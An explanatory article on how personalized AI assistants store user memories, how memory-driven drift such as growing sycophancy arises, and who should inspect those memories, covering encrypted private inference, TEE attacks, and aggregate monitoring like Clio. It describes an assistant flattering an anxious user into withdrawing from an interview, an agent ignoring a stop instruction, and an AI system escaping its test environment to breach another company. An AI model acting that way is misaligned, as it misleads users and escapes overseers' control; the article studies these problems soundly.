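# User privacy and the inspection of personalized AI memories for drift

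## What a personalized assistant stores and how it could be inspected

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot or software agent that keeps information about its user from one conversation to the next and uses it in later answers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot all do this. Users don't have to explain their projects, tastes and circumstances again, but their assistant can come to behave differently from every other copy of the same product. Anyone who wants to find out whether it has gone wrong may have to read records as private as a diary. People disagree about whether only the user should inspect them, or also the provider, the company that runs the model and the service.

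### How one model becomes millions of assistants

Chatting with a language model almost never changes its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, as Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026). Instead, the application around the model stores notes about the user and puts a selection of them into the model's context, the text the model receives along with the user's new message. Without notes in the context, the model answers the user as it would someone new.

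An instance is the shared model together with one user's memory and history. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about memory for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, includes pairs of answers that show how far two instances can differ. In one example, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. ChatGPT suggests the Marina Bay skyline and street-food halls without memory, but wildlife parks, breaks from the heat and restaurants with proper tables when it has memory. This user photographs animals, needs strong air conditioning to sleep and dislikes cramped seating.

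### What the memory store contains

The memory store is everything that remains about a user between conversations. Providers build it in several ways, and most products combine them.

Saved entries are short statements about the user. ChatGPT has had them since April 2024. At first it wrote them only during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember a travel date. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now adds to a list of short topic files during the chat, and the user can open, edit or delete each one.

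A generated profile is a running description of the user, written by a background process that reads many chats. OpenAI, which calls its version of the process "dreaming", added it alongside saved entries in April 2025 and built a new memory system on it in 2026. The process also revises what it wrote earlier, so in August it describes a trip planned for July as one the user has taken. The profile can therefore change without the user typing a correction. Users see a summary of the profile, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary can leave things out.

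In retrieval, the application searches old chats, files or connected services such as email when the user asks a question, and copies what it finds into the context. Claude's searches appear in the conversation as visible steps. ChatGPT searches only when the history seems likely to improve the answer. Google's Gemini can draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and search history. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, notes that one person's emails and photos often exceed the model's million-token context by orders of magnitude (a token is a word or part of a word). Google's software therefore has to select and condense, and the material it uses may differ considerably from one answer to the next.

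Agents, which carry out longer tasks such as programming, write notes for their own later use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes on the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections, project decisions and where to find outside information. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index at the start of every session and opens the detailed files when it needs them. Anthropic adds that Claude treats these notes as context, not as enforced rules, so a note makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

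The storage location of these memories limits who could inspect them. Microsoft 365 Copilot puts memories in a hidden folder of the user's work mailbox, and Microsoft tells employers' administrators how to search, export and delete them. Anthropic does not let an organisation's owners view a member's individual memories, but it includes memory entries in the data exports that administrators can run. Claude Code writes memories to the user's own disk, as does OpenAI's programming agent Codex, described in OpenAI's *Memories*. Developers who add Anthropic's *Memory tool* to their applications provide their own storage. In those cases the provider may have no lasting store of the notes, but its servers receive them whenever the agent loads them into the context of a model running there.

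### Six months with an anxious user

Ines, an invented user, works in an accounts department and worries a great deal about her job. In January she asks her assistant whether to apply for a team leader's post. It tells her to apply and points out two weaknesses in her application. She replies that the criticism kept her awake, and asks for a softer tone. The assistant saves the entry "Ines prefers gentle feedback."

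In March the background process reads several weeks of late-night chats and adds to Ines's profile that she is anxious about decisions at work and finds reassurance helpful. By May, after more rewriting, it has changed the profile to say that she needs reassurance and that criticism upsets her. In June she has an interview for another post, and the day before it she wants to pull out. The app retrieves the profile, along with an April chat in which the instance had agreed that her manager was against her. The instance replies that withdrawing is a healthy choice, whereas in January it would have asked her why she wanted to.

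None of these steps looks like a malfunction. Ines did ask for a gentler tone. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summarizing loses detail and alters the strength of a recorded preference, and the change from "prefers" to "needs" is of this kind. Each agreeable reply then becomes part of the history used to produce the next profile.

A ban on storing health information would not necessarily help. By default Claude does not save health topics, but Anthropic says it does remember communication preferences, so a filter could block the word "anxiety" and still let through "avoid criticism". Such a note could plausibly make at least some models more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) linked memory profiles to the largest rises in agreement in three of the five models it tested, but found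 no significant rise in GPT 5.1. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) traces much of a similar effect to the step that turns chats into notes.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting, unwanted change in one instance's behaviour that comes from its memory store and not from a change to the shared model. Some notation helps distinguish it from related concepts. Let A(M, S, q) be the answer that model M gives to question q with access to store S. Let S₀ be an empty store, S₁ Ines's store in January and S₆ her store in June. If her instance has drifted, then for the same M and q, A(M, S₆, q) will be worse than A(M, S₁, q).

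If Ines had instead begun to ask about smaller worries, where there is less to object to, her conversations would contain fewer challenges, but the January and June stores would yield much the same answer to any fixed question. If the shared model flatters everybody, A(M, S₀, q) is already too agreeable, and the provider can discover the fault without inspecting anyone's memories. A new model version in April could also change the answers, so an inspector has to run both stores on the same version. If the new version gives more weight to notes that were harmless before, the definition attributes the change to the model, even though only users with such notes would notice it.

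Researchers already make such comparisons. *DRIFTLENS* (Reddy, 2026) compares a model's reasoning on a question with and without stored user attributes, after checking how much the reasoning varies for reasons unrelated to content. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses paired runs to attribute an agent's changed action to a particular memory.

Comparing answers can't settle whether a difference between them is unwanted. The two Singapore itineraries differ a great deal, as they should, because the product is meant to personalize them. Google admits that personalization can also produce unwanted results, which it calls "tunnel vision". For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets a tour of coffee shops. *PersistBench* (2026) avoids the problem by defining memory-induced sycophancy only for questions whose proper answer should not depend on the user's beliefs or traits.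 That works well for factual questions but not for Ines, because good advice about an interview should take her anxiety into account. Somebody has to judge how much agreement is too much, and Ines, her provider and a psychologist might judge differently.

An accurate store can also cause drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* uses "memory drift" for stored knowledge that moves away from the truth, which is a fault in the notes but not yet in the model's behaviour. It may be true that criticism upsets Ines, and the damage comes from what the model does with that fact.

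### What an inspector could examine

The memory store is the most concentrated record. Anyone who opened Ines's would learn within a minute that she is anxious, where she works and what she thinks of her manager. Real stores are just as intimate. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) quote a ChatGPT entry about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. An inspector looking for drift would find possible causes in the store, and would notice the line about criticism, especially beside the January version. But as Tallam points out in *Layered Mutability* (2026), a reviewer can read what a system has stored without knowing how strongly it will shape later decisions. Jain and colleagues found differences between models which suggest that the same profile can strongly affect one model and barely affect another. The January version may also be gone. Microsoft's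 audit log does not record Copilot's memory actions, and Anthropic does not log individual members' edits to Claude's memory, though Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a record that shows developers which agent and session wrote each note.

Conversations reveal far more, including things that no summary kept and things about people who never used the assistant, such as the manager. They are also long. The 38 students whose chats Jain and colleagues collected averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens in two weeks. At that rate, six months of use comes to roughly 1,200 queries and 450,000 tokens, the length of several novels. But transcripts let the inspector see the behaviour itself and count how often the instance questioned Ines's plans in January and in June. They don't show what the same model would have told her in June with an empty store, so the inspector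 can mistake a change in her questions for a change in the instance.

Test questions supply that missing comparison. The inspector puts a fixed set of questions to the instance, puts the same set to the model with no memory or with an earlier copy of the store, and compares the answers. Nobody has to read the store, but the answers can reveal its contents. OpenAI's Singapore itinerary, for example, opens by listing the user's needs and dislikes. The privacy of a test therefore depends on whether a person reads the replies or a program reports only a score. The questions must also relate to the relevant notes in the store. A test of arithmetic would probably find nothing wrong with Ines's instance, but a question about whether to skip an interview might reveal a problem. Users can already run a crude version of this test with Google's "Try without personalization" option, which regenerates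 a Gemini reply. ChatGPT's temporary chats can use existing memories without adding to them, so a test run there doesn't alter the store.

Statistics over many instances, such as the share of advice replies that contain some disagreement, reveal the least about any one person, provided the groups are large and the method is sound. They might show that assistants in general become more agreeable after six months of use, but that finding would need careful interpretation because people who stay for six months may differ from those who leave. A change in Ines's instance would also barely affect an average over a million users.

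### Four positions on who should look

Each position favours a different mixture of these objects.

- Only the user should be able to read the memory store, and the provider should build its service so that its own staff cannot.
- The provider should watch for drift through aggregate monitoring, in which analysts study many users' conversations but see only group descriptions and counts.
- The provider should be able to open one person's records when it has a specific reason, such as a complaint or a safety alert.
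- Users should inspect their own assistants, with much better tools than today's settings pages give them.

If a provider can detect drift by testing the model with an empty memory store, it doesn't need to inspect Ines's memories. If memories cause drift that such tests miss, aggregate monitoring is useful only if group summaries can reveal a single drifting assistant, and it is the less intrusive method only if the summaries actually protect the people in them. Data-protection law affects all four positions, especially the opening of individual records.

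User tools may not be enough to catch drift, because the user may not see it as a problem. Ines may read every note in her store, recognise herself in it, and like the June assistant better than the January one. If she sees nothing wrong and the provider sees only averages, nobody who could recognise or correct her assistant's drift can observe it.

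## The case for keeping memories closed to the provider

People who want memories closed to the provider can accept that an assistant like Ines's might drift unseen. They think a company able to read everyone's memories is more dangerous than the drift it might find. Moxie Marlinspike, who built the encrypted messenger Signal, has made the general argument forcefully. He now runs Confer, a chatbot service whose conversations he says he cannot read.

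### Watching models instead of users

In a November 2026 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*, Marlinspike criticized the way AI companies look for misuse. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, he described companies scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst cases to human reviewers. Such a system has to examine everyone to find a few dangerous people, and Marlinspike called it larger and more efficient than any earlier machinery of mass surveillance.

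He thinks chatbots are especially risky because they feel private and so invite confession. He says users believe they are talking to an assistant that knows them as a friend, "but actually, it's a huge group chat with many, many more people". This concern applies more strongly to a memory store than to a single chat, because the store condenses months of confessions.

Marlinspike wants the labs to monitor their models instead. They would train narrow models that each detect one kind of bad behaviour, and run them on the general-purpose models. Cowen mentioned an incident in which an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, and asked whether one AI monitoring another could count as real oversight. Marlinspike said it could.

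The line between watching models and watching users is fairly clear for misuse but less clear for drift. A detector trained to recognise flattery could test the shared model with an empty memory store, without using anyone's data. But it would miss the fault in Ines's assistant, which gives bad advice only when notes about her enter the context. To catch that fault, the detector would have to run on her conversations or her memory store. Marlinspike's principle might allow this if no employee could see the detector's input, but it would not allow an employee to open her profile to find out why the assistant told her to withdraw from an interview.

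The argument applies to agents as well as chat. *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Whittaker, Signal's president, warned in June 2026 that agents such as Microsoft's Copilot amount to a backdoor to private data. An agent that reads its user's messages to help can copy their contents into its notes, and the encryption that protected the messages in transit does not protect those notes.

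### Courts, contractors and thieves

Even if a provider promises to read memories only when looking for drift, it can't promise that nobody else will obtain them. A lawsuit over ChatGPT has already tested this.

The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for users' conversations as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and then 20 million, which OpenAI drew at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that might contain Times articles, along with statistics on how people used ChatGPT. The Times refused, and its lawyers pointed out that another AI company had handed over five million private chats in an unrelated case.

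On 5 January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's order that OpenAI produce the entire sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs rather than a filtered selection, as National Law Review (2026) reported. Stein also rejected the argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He found that Wang had properly weighed privacy against the relevance of the logs, which OpenAI was to anonymize, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI confirms in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg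 Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

OpenAI, a defendant with its own reasons to limit the evidence, made the case sound more alarming than it was. The company removed names, passwords and other identifying details before handing over the chats. Only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and their technical consultants were allowed to see them, and they could not publish them. The orders also covered conversations, not memory stores. But the people in the sample had no connection to the dispute, and the provider's promise of privacy did not protect them. A court could apply the same balancing test to memories if they were relevant to a future case. A provider that held memories only in encrypted form, without the keys, could hand over nothing readable except account details and whatever else it kept outside the encryption.

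A provider's employees and contractors can read users' messages without a court order. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) describes leaked internal documents and real prompts showing that people read ChatGPT users' messages, some containing sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. This was part of the company's ordinary work, so a user's messages could be read without anyone breaking a rule.

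Theft is harder to measure, because a victim rarely learns which company leaked a secret. To trace it, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts, sent the prompts to companies that run AI models, and waited to see whether anybody used the secrets. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many such companies, disconnected three of them after his results appeared. The experiment shows that someone was reading and using text that customers had sent only to a model. The three companies were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, so it doesn't show that the makers of the best-known assistants, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, leak secrets.

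### What users expect, and what they do when watched

Research on chatbot users suggests that many misunderstand who can read their chats. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), interviewed 19 users of chatbots built on language models. The users weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience, often misunderstanding what the system did with their data. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental-health support. Participants wrongly assumed that the rules protecting what a patient tells a therapist also covered their chats. Both studies are too small to show how common these misunderstandings are.

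An older experiment is more relevant to inspection because it tested whether believing that a human is observing changes what people reveal. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 adults talk about their lives with a virtual interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking only to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed sadness more openly.

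Studies of state surveillance also suggest that people read and write less freely when they think they are being watched. Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government monitoring of the internet. In his later survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, a majority said they would be less likely to write about certain topics online if they knew the government was watching. The effect on users of AI assistants could be much smaller, because a company checking its product for faults is less frightening than an intelligence agency, and what people say in surveys often differs from what they do.

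Privacy would still matter for drift. If Ines expected an engineer to read her memories, she might stop mentioning her manager, or describe her anxiety as a scheduling problem. Her assistant would then base its advice on a less accurate account of her, and an inspector checking for drift would be examining that same account.

The evidence against this case is that many people already use assistants whose providers can read their chats. In November 2025 OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users, and it could read their consumer chats and, unless they opted out, use them for training. Usage figures don't show whether these people knew this and didn't mind, or didn't know, but the interviews suggest that at least some didn't know.

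### How a private assistant works

End-to-end encryption is enough for a messenger because the company only carries messages between phones, but an assistant's server has to process the text. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes them as expensive and esoteric. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) note in *Mind the Trust Gap* that existing privacy techniques either make answers worse or run several orders of magnitude slower.

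Most private assistants therefore use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading its contents. If Ines had such an assistant with a long-term memory, it could work as follows.

1. Her phone creates a key that stays under her control. Confer derives its keys from a passkey, a login credential that a phone typically unlocks with a fingerprint or face, according to Particle.news' *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service*.
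2. The app encrypts her memory store with this key before uploading it. The provider stores a scrambled copy and has no means of unscrambling it.
3. When Ines asks a question, her phone first demands an attestation. The chip signs a certificate containing a fingerprint of the program it is running, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program. The phone checks the chip maker's signature and compares the fingerprint with the one published for the program's public source code.
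4. The phone and the sealed program agree on a temporary key that nobody else knows.
5. The phone sends the question and the relevant memories under that key. The program decrypts them inside the trusted execution environment, and the model reads them there as ordinary text.
6. The program encrypts the answer and sends it back. If the conversation has produced a new note, the app encrypts the note with Ines's own key and stores it, and the program erases its working copy.

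A provider could cheat at the fourth step. In the classic method, the phone and the sealed program both start with a public number g. The phone picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and the program picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The phone then computes (gᵇ)ᵃ and the program computes (gᵃ)ᵇ. Both results equal gᵃᵇ, which becomes the basis of the shared key. An eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ has no practical way to compute gᵃᵇ. But if the provider replaced gᵇ with its own number, the phone would end up sharing a key with the provider. The signed certificate therefore has to include both gᵇ and the program's fingerprint, so that the phone can verify that gᵇ came from the program.

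Speed is not much of an obstacle. Biderman and colleagues ran this kind of exchange with an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and found the delay negligible for reasonably large models.

Memory is harder to keep closed to the provider than a single chat, because the process that generates a profile needs old conversations in readable form, perhaps at night when the user's phone is off. A designer can run the process on the phone, wait until the phone connects and unlocks the conversations for the trusted execution environment, or leave a key with the sealed program so that it can run without the phone. The last option is the most convenient but gives an attacker the most time. Search is also harder, because software can't easily find the April chat about Ines's manager among files it can't read.

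Encrypted memories also have to stay secure for longer than a temporary key does, because a thief could copy them today and keep them until someone finds a way to decrypt them. Marlinspike answered "I don't know" when Cowen asked him whether AI's recent results in mathematics would break cryptography.

### What companies had shipped by December 2026

Confer is the most complete example open to the public. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did for messaging*, from January 2026, explains that Confer runs its models and supporting software in a trusted execution environment, uses only open-source software that users can verify, and encrypts stored conversations so that neither the operator nor the police can read them. Confer therefore keeps a lasting private history, and its $35 monthly plan adds "personalization features", though these may not include a profile that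 the service rewrites automatically, as ChatGPT does.

The largest companies have built private clouds for narrower jobs. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Apple, Google and Meta as already running them. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It designed the system to keep nothing after sending the answer, so any long-term memory would have to be stored on the device and sent with each request. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 with Pixel phone features such as summaries of recordings, but did not include the Gemini app's memory.

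Meta first offered private processing in WhatsApp, where it can summarise messages without showing them to the company, and has since extended it to other apps. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised a "fully private mode" for personal agents. *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse gave each user a separate virtual machine, but that a planned option to block Meta's access to it was not yet available in late September. By default, Meta could use people's interactions with Muse to train its models. If the private mode arrives as promised, it could cover the kind of lasting agent data that the other private clouds leave out.

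In the same November 2025 post that attacked the Times, OpenAI said it planned to add client-side encryption to ChatGPT. The user's device would encrypt messages, and conversations would be inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and a small team of human reviewers might see only the most serious cases, such as a threat to kill somebody, a plan to hurt people or a danger to computer security. OpenAI can keep both promises only if the encryption has an exception that lets flagged text reach the reviewers, or if the reviewers work without the text. Bad career advice from Ines's assistant would probably not trigger a review in either case, because it doesn't threaten anyone's life.

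A year later, on 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing a related technology, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. It runs OpenAI's models inside attested trusted execution environments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company gave no date for general release, although the employee leading the project called it a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone". OpenAI markets the wider package, Private Intelligence, for "sensitive business work". The package did not include consumer ChatGPT, with its saved entries and generated profiles.

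| Provider | In use | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Confer | Public chat service | Encrypted chat history; "personalization features" on the paid plan |
| Meta | Private processing in WhatsApp and some other apps | Private mode for Muse promised, still to come in late September 2026 |
| Apple | Private Cloud Compute | Original design keeps nothing after each answer |
| Google | Private AI Compute | Began with phone features, without the Gemini app's memory |
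| OpenAI | Private Inference, in early tests with businesses | Consumer ChatGPT's memory not included |

OpenAI has made more progress on the automated half of its plan than on encrypting consumer chats. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing for business customers whose data OpenAI promises not to keep. The customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software searches for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI an alert with a category and a severity, but no text. The customer receives the full alert and can share the conversations in an appeal. Suspected images of child sexual abuse are an exception, because OpenAI's staff review them and the law requires the company to report them.

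OpenAI designed the system mainly to counter misuse, but one of its examples is an agent that keeps going after its user has told it to stop. That is a fault in the assistant that, like drift, may show only over several exchanges. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, defends the general approach in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He argues that providers have to investigate failures, but that it is a mistake to assume they need broad access to users' data to do so.

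Anthropic instead required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they wanted to use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September it announced an alternative called EFS, in which the data stays in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated alerts go straight to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to review anything, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Companies with lawyers and security teams have therefore obtained protections that Ines can't buy from either provider, even though her chats are at least as personal.

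### Doubts about sealed hardware

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has long campaigned for encryption, does not think trusted execution environments resolve the conflict between AI and secure messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) explain that end-to-end encryption provides a mathematical guarantee that the company carrying a message cannot read it. That guarantee ends when the message reaches a phone, and AI features blur the boundary further. Portnoy and Klosowski worry less about features that run entirely on the phone than about more computationally demanding ones, which send private text to a company's server and rely on a trusted execution environment to protect it there.

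A server of this kind has to meet several requirements at once. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) article that discusses Meta's system, lists three: nobody can copy data off the machine, the machine runs exactly the software the user expects, and the user can obtain proof of this remotely, which is called attestation. If any one fails, the other two don't help much. The article calls the foundations "shaky," especially when the adversary is as powerful as Meta itself. The operator owns the building, employs the technicians and can handle the chips. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the secret keys behind attestation.

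Software flaws have also caused trouble. The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system before launch and found several flaws that broke its privacy model, and Meta then fixed them all. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) traces such failures to missing checks and to "unmeasured" inputs, which the sealed program reads but its fingerprint does not cover. An attacker could change such an input and the attestation would still look correct.

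Two incidents in November 2026 involved smaller companies that sell private inference, which runs models inside trusted execution environments. Phala, one of the three that OpenRouter disconnected, had left a server in a bypass mode meant for developers, and attackers reached it through a monitoring dashboard. Miller argues that the sealed hardware, used properly, should have stopped them. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but the program inside had an administrative function with no password. A second mistake exposed that function to the internet, so an attacker could run malicious code inside the sealed environment. A correct attestation shows which program is running, but that program may still have security flaws.

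Public code doesn't guarantee that somebody will notice its flaws. Volunteer reviewers had flagged NEAR AI's missing password in August but overlooked the two steps the attacker used. In four reviews, one of them by Miller, volunteers missed a weakness at the chatbot company Venice that resembles the cheat in the key exchange. The key for encrypting answers travelled outside the protected part of the message, so an insider at Venice could have replaced it and read the answers.

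Sealed hardware makes memories harder for the provider to read, but it doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* reports that researchers found trusted execution environments insufficient for the strict confidentiality expected of end-to-end encryption. But an ordinary chatbot has no technical barrier against its provider. With a well-built private assistant, a curious employee can't open Ines's profile from a desk, and a court can't obtain it with a routine order to hand over stored records. A determined company or a skilled attacker might still get in, but it would take more effort and carry a greater risk of discovery.

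### When a user reports odd behaviour

Suppose Ines does become suspicious and writes to the provider in June that her assistant used to challenge her and now agrees with everything. At an ordinary provider, an engineer with permission could open her memory store, find the line about criticism, and ask the same model her interview question with and without that line. If the advice changed, the engineer would have found a cause. They could then look for the software version that turned "prefers" into "needs" and search for other users whose profiles it had rewritten in the same way.

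At a closed provider, the engineer can do none of this without Ines's help. They can't read the store or repeat the conversation, so they can't tell whether what she noticed was caused by her notes, a new version of the shared model, or a change in her questions. They can't check whether a hundred other complaints have the same cause. If she loses her keys, they can't restore her memories either.

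Some of that loss is smaller than it looks. Providers who can read memories don't always keep the old versions or the logs needed to reconstruct what happened, as the gaps in Microsoft's and Anthropic's records show. The engineer at the closed provider can still test the model on synthetic users, invented people with invented memories, to see whether any receive the same bad advice. They can also supply a program that checks Ines's assistant for drift on her phone or inside the trusted execution environment and gives the result only to her.

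They can also ask her to share what she has, as OpenAI's business customers may do when they dispute an alert. That would work best if the app let her send only the relevant note and conversation. Exporting everything would also give the engineer her late-night chats, and Ines chose a private assistant so that nobody at the company would read them. But she may not know which note to send, because the line about criticism looks harmless to her. The engineer might recognise it as the problem but can't see that it exists.

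Repair is even harder if the fault affects many users. Suppose tests with synthetic users show that the March version of the background process exaggerated people's sensitivities. The provider can correct the process, but it can't open the profiles already written to see which ones are wrong. It would have to send out a repair program to run under each user's own key. It would then have to rely on users, or on a count of the changes made, to learn whether the program had removed exaggerations or true statements about people who do find criticism hard to bear.

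## The case for monitoring anonymous summaries

Supporters of aggregate monitoring think a provider can use group descriptions and counts to learn whether complaints like Ines's have a common cause, without an engineer reading her profile. The best-documented system for producing these descriptions and counts is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider needs such a system because tests before release catch only the problems their designers thought of. Users also send Claude millions of messages a day, too many for people to read. Probably nobody designed a test for an anxious accountant whose assistant has stopped arguing with her, but if the same thing is happening to thousands of people, it should show up as a pattern.

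Anthropic has used Clio to find faults in its own safety filters. For each group of conversations, the company compared Claude's ratings of how harmful the conversations were with how often the filters flagged them. It found that the filters were wrongly flagging résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Clio also exposed a spam operation spread across many accounts, in which no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic did this safety work with a version of Clio that omits some of the privacy protections and can link results to accounts, so these findings are weaker evidence for the anonymous version.

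### From a conversation to a group description

Suppose Ines uses Claude, and a random sample includes her conversation from the night before a job interview. In it, she names her manager and the freight company interviewing her, and mentions that she slept for three hours. Claude tells her that withdrawing is a healthy choice.

An analyst who wants to know how Claude handles career advice starts by writing questions, which Anthropic calls facets. One might be "What guidance is this person asking for?" Another, an example from Anthropic, is "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" Claude reads the whole conversation and answers each question. The 2024 prompt for open-ended questions required answers of at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. Ines's conversation might become "The user asked whether to withdraw from a job interview because of anxiety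 and a difficult manager", and the answer to the question about pushing back might be "no". These answers omit the names, the three hours' sleep and her own wording. The original conversation stays on Anthropic's servers.

A second model converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software then sorts the embeddings with a standard method called k-means clustering. It starts with k points as centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. In symbols, it tries to minimise

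Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centre of its cluster. Ines's sentence lands near those of other people who are thinking of skipping an interview. Her "no" stays attached to the record but has no effect on the grouping. Anthropic doesn't publish its values of k, because they would help abusers work out how much activity they could hide.

The software next drops any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations. Otherwise, one talkative person could fill a cluster alone. If Ines had asked about something very unusual, her conversation could be dropped. Anthropic now also merges some clusters that are too small, so a published cluster can combine quite different activities.

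Claude then writes a name and a two-sentence description for each surviving cluster. It works from 50 randomly chosen summaries inside the cluster and, to help it say what sets the group apart, the 50 closest ones outside it. In a large cluster, Ines's summary probably isn't among the 50. Using another prompt, Claude grades each description for privacy from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (contains nothing specific). A description that named the freight company would get a 2. The software deletes clusters with low grades.

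Finally, Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings, and the analyst explores them on a map or as a tree. The entry that includes Ines might be titled "Advise on withdrawing from job interviews" and show 640 conversations, with Claude pushing back in 31% of them. The analyst can't tell that Ines is one of the users, and nothing connects her June conversation with the January one in which the assistant did challenge her.

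Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, so a provider could afford to repeat it every week.

### How Anthropic tested it in 2024

In the main test of Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 topics and had Claude write 19,476 invented chats about them in 15 languages. Clio grouped the chats without knowing the topics, then assigned each group to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the chats correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it placed 84% correctly. These scores measure how accurately Clio identifies what a conversation is about, and Anthropic warns against citing them as evidence of how accurately it judges the assistant's behaviour.

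An automated auditor graded material from 5,000 real conversations for privacy at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation, as did about 1.5% of Claude's summaries of them. The auditor found no private information in the final cluster descriptions. It had scored 98% on a separate set of 1,237 examples, many of which the team had made by inserting fictional private details into harmless descriptions.

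Anthropic's staff still had to read 200 conversations to check the summaries. They judged that 93% of the summaries of randomly chosen conversations were accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. If Ines had spent an hour on spreadsheets before mentioning the interview, her summary might not have included it.

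The tests used Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Repeating the tests today would probably produce better summaries.

### Outside researchers try the system

One objection is that a provider studying its own product can choose which questions to ask. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups choose them instead: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

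Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude chatbot and METR studied Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the samples covered only the Free, Pro and Max plans, leaving out Team and Enterprise accounts and customers who reach Claude through its programming interface. The sample could therefore have included Ines's private account but not one supplied by her employer. For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models.

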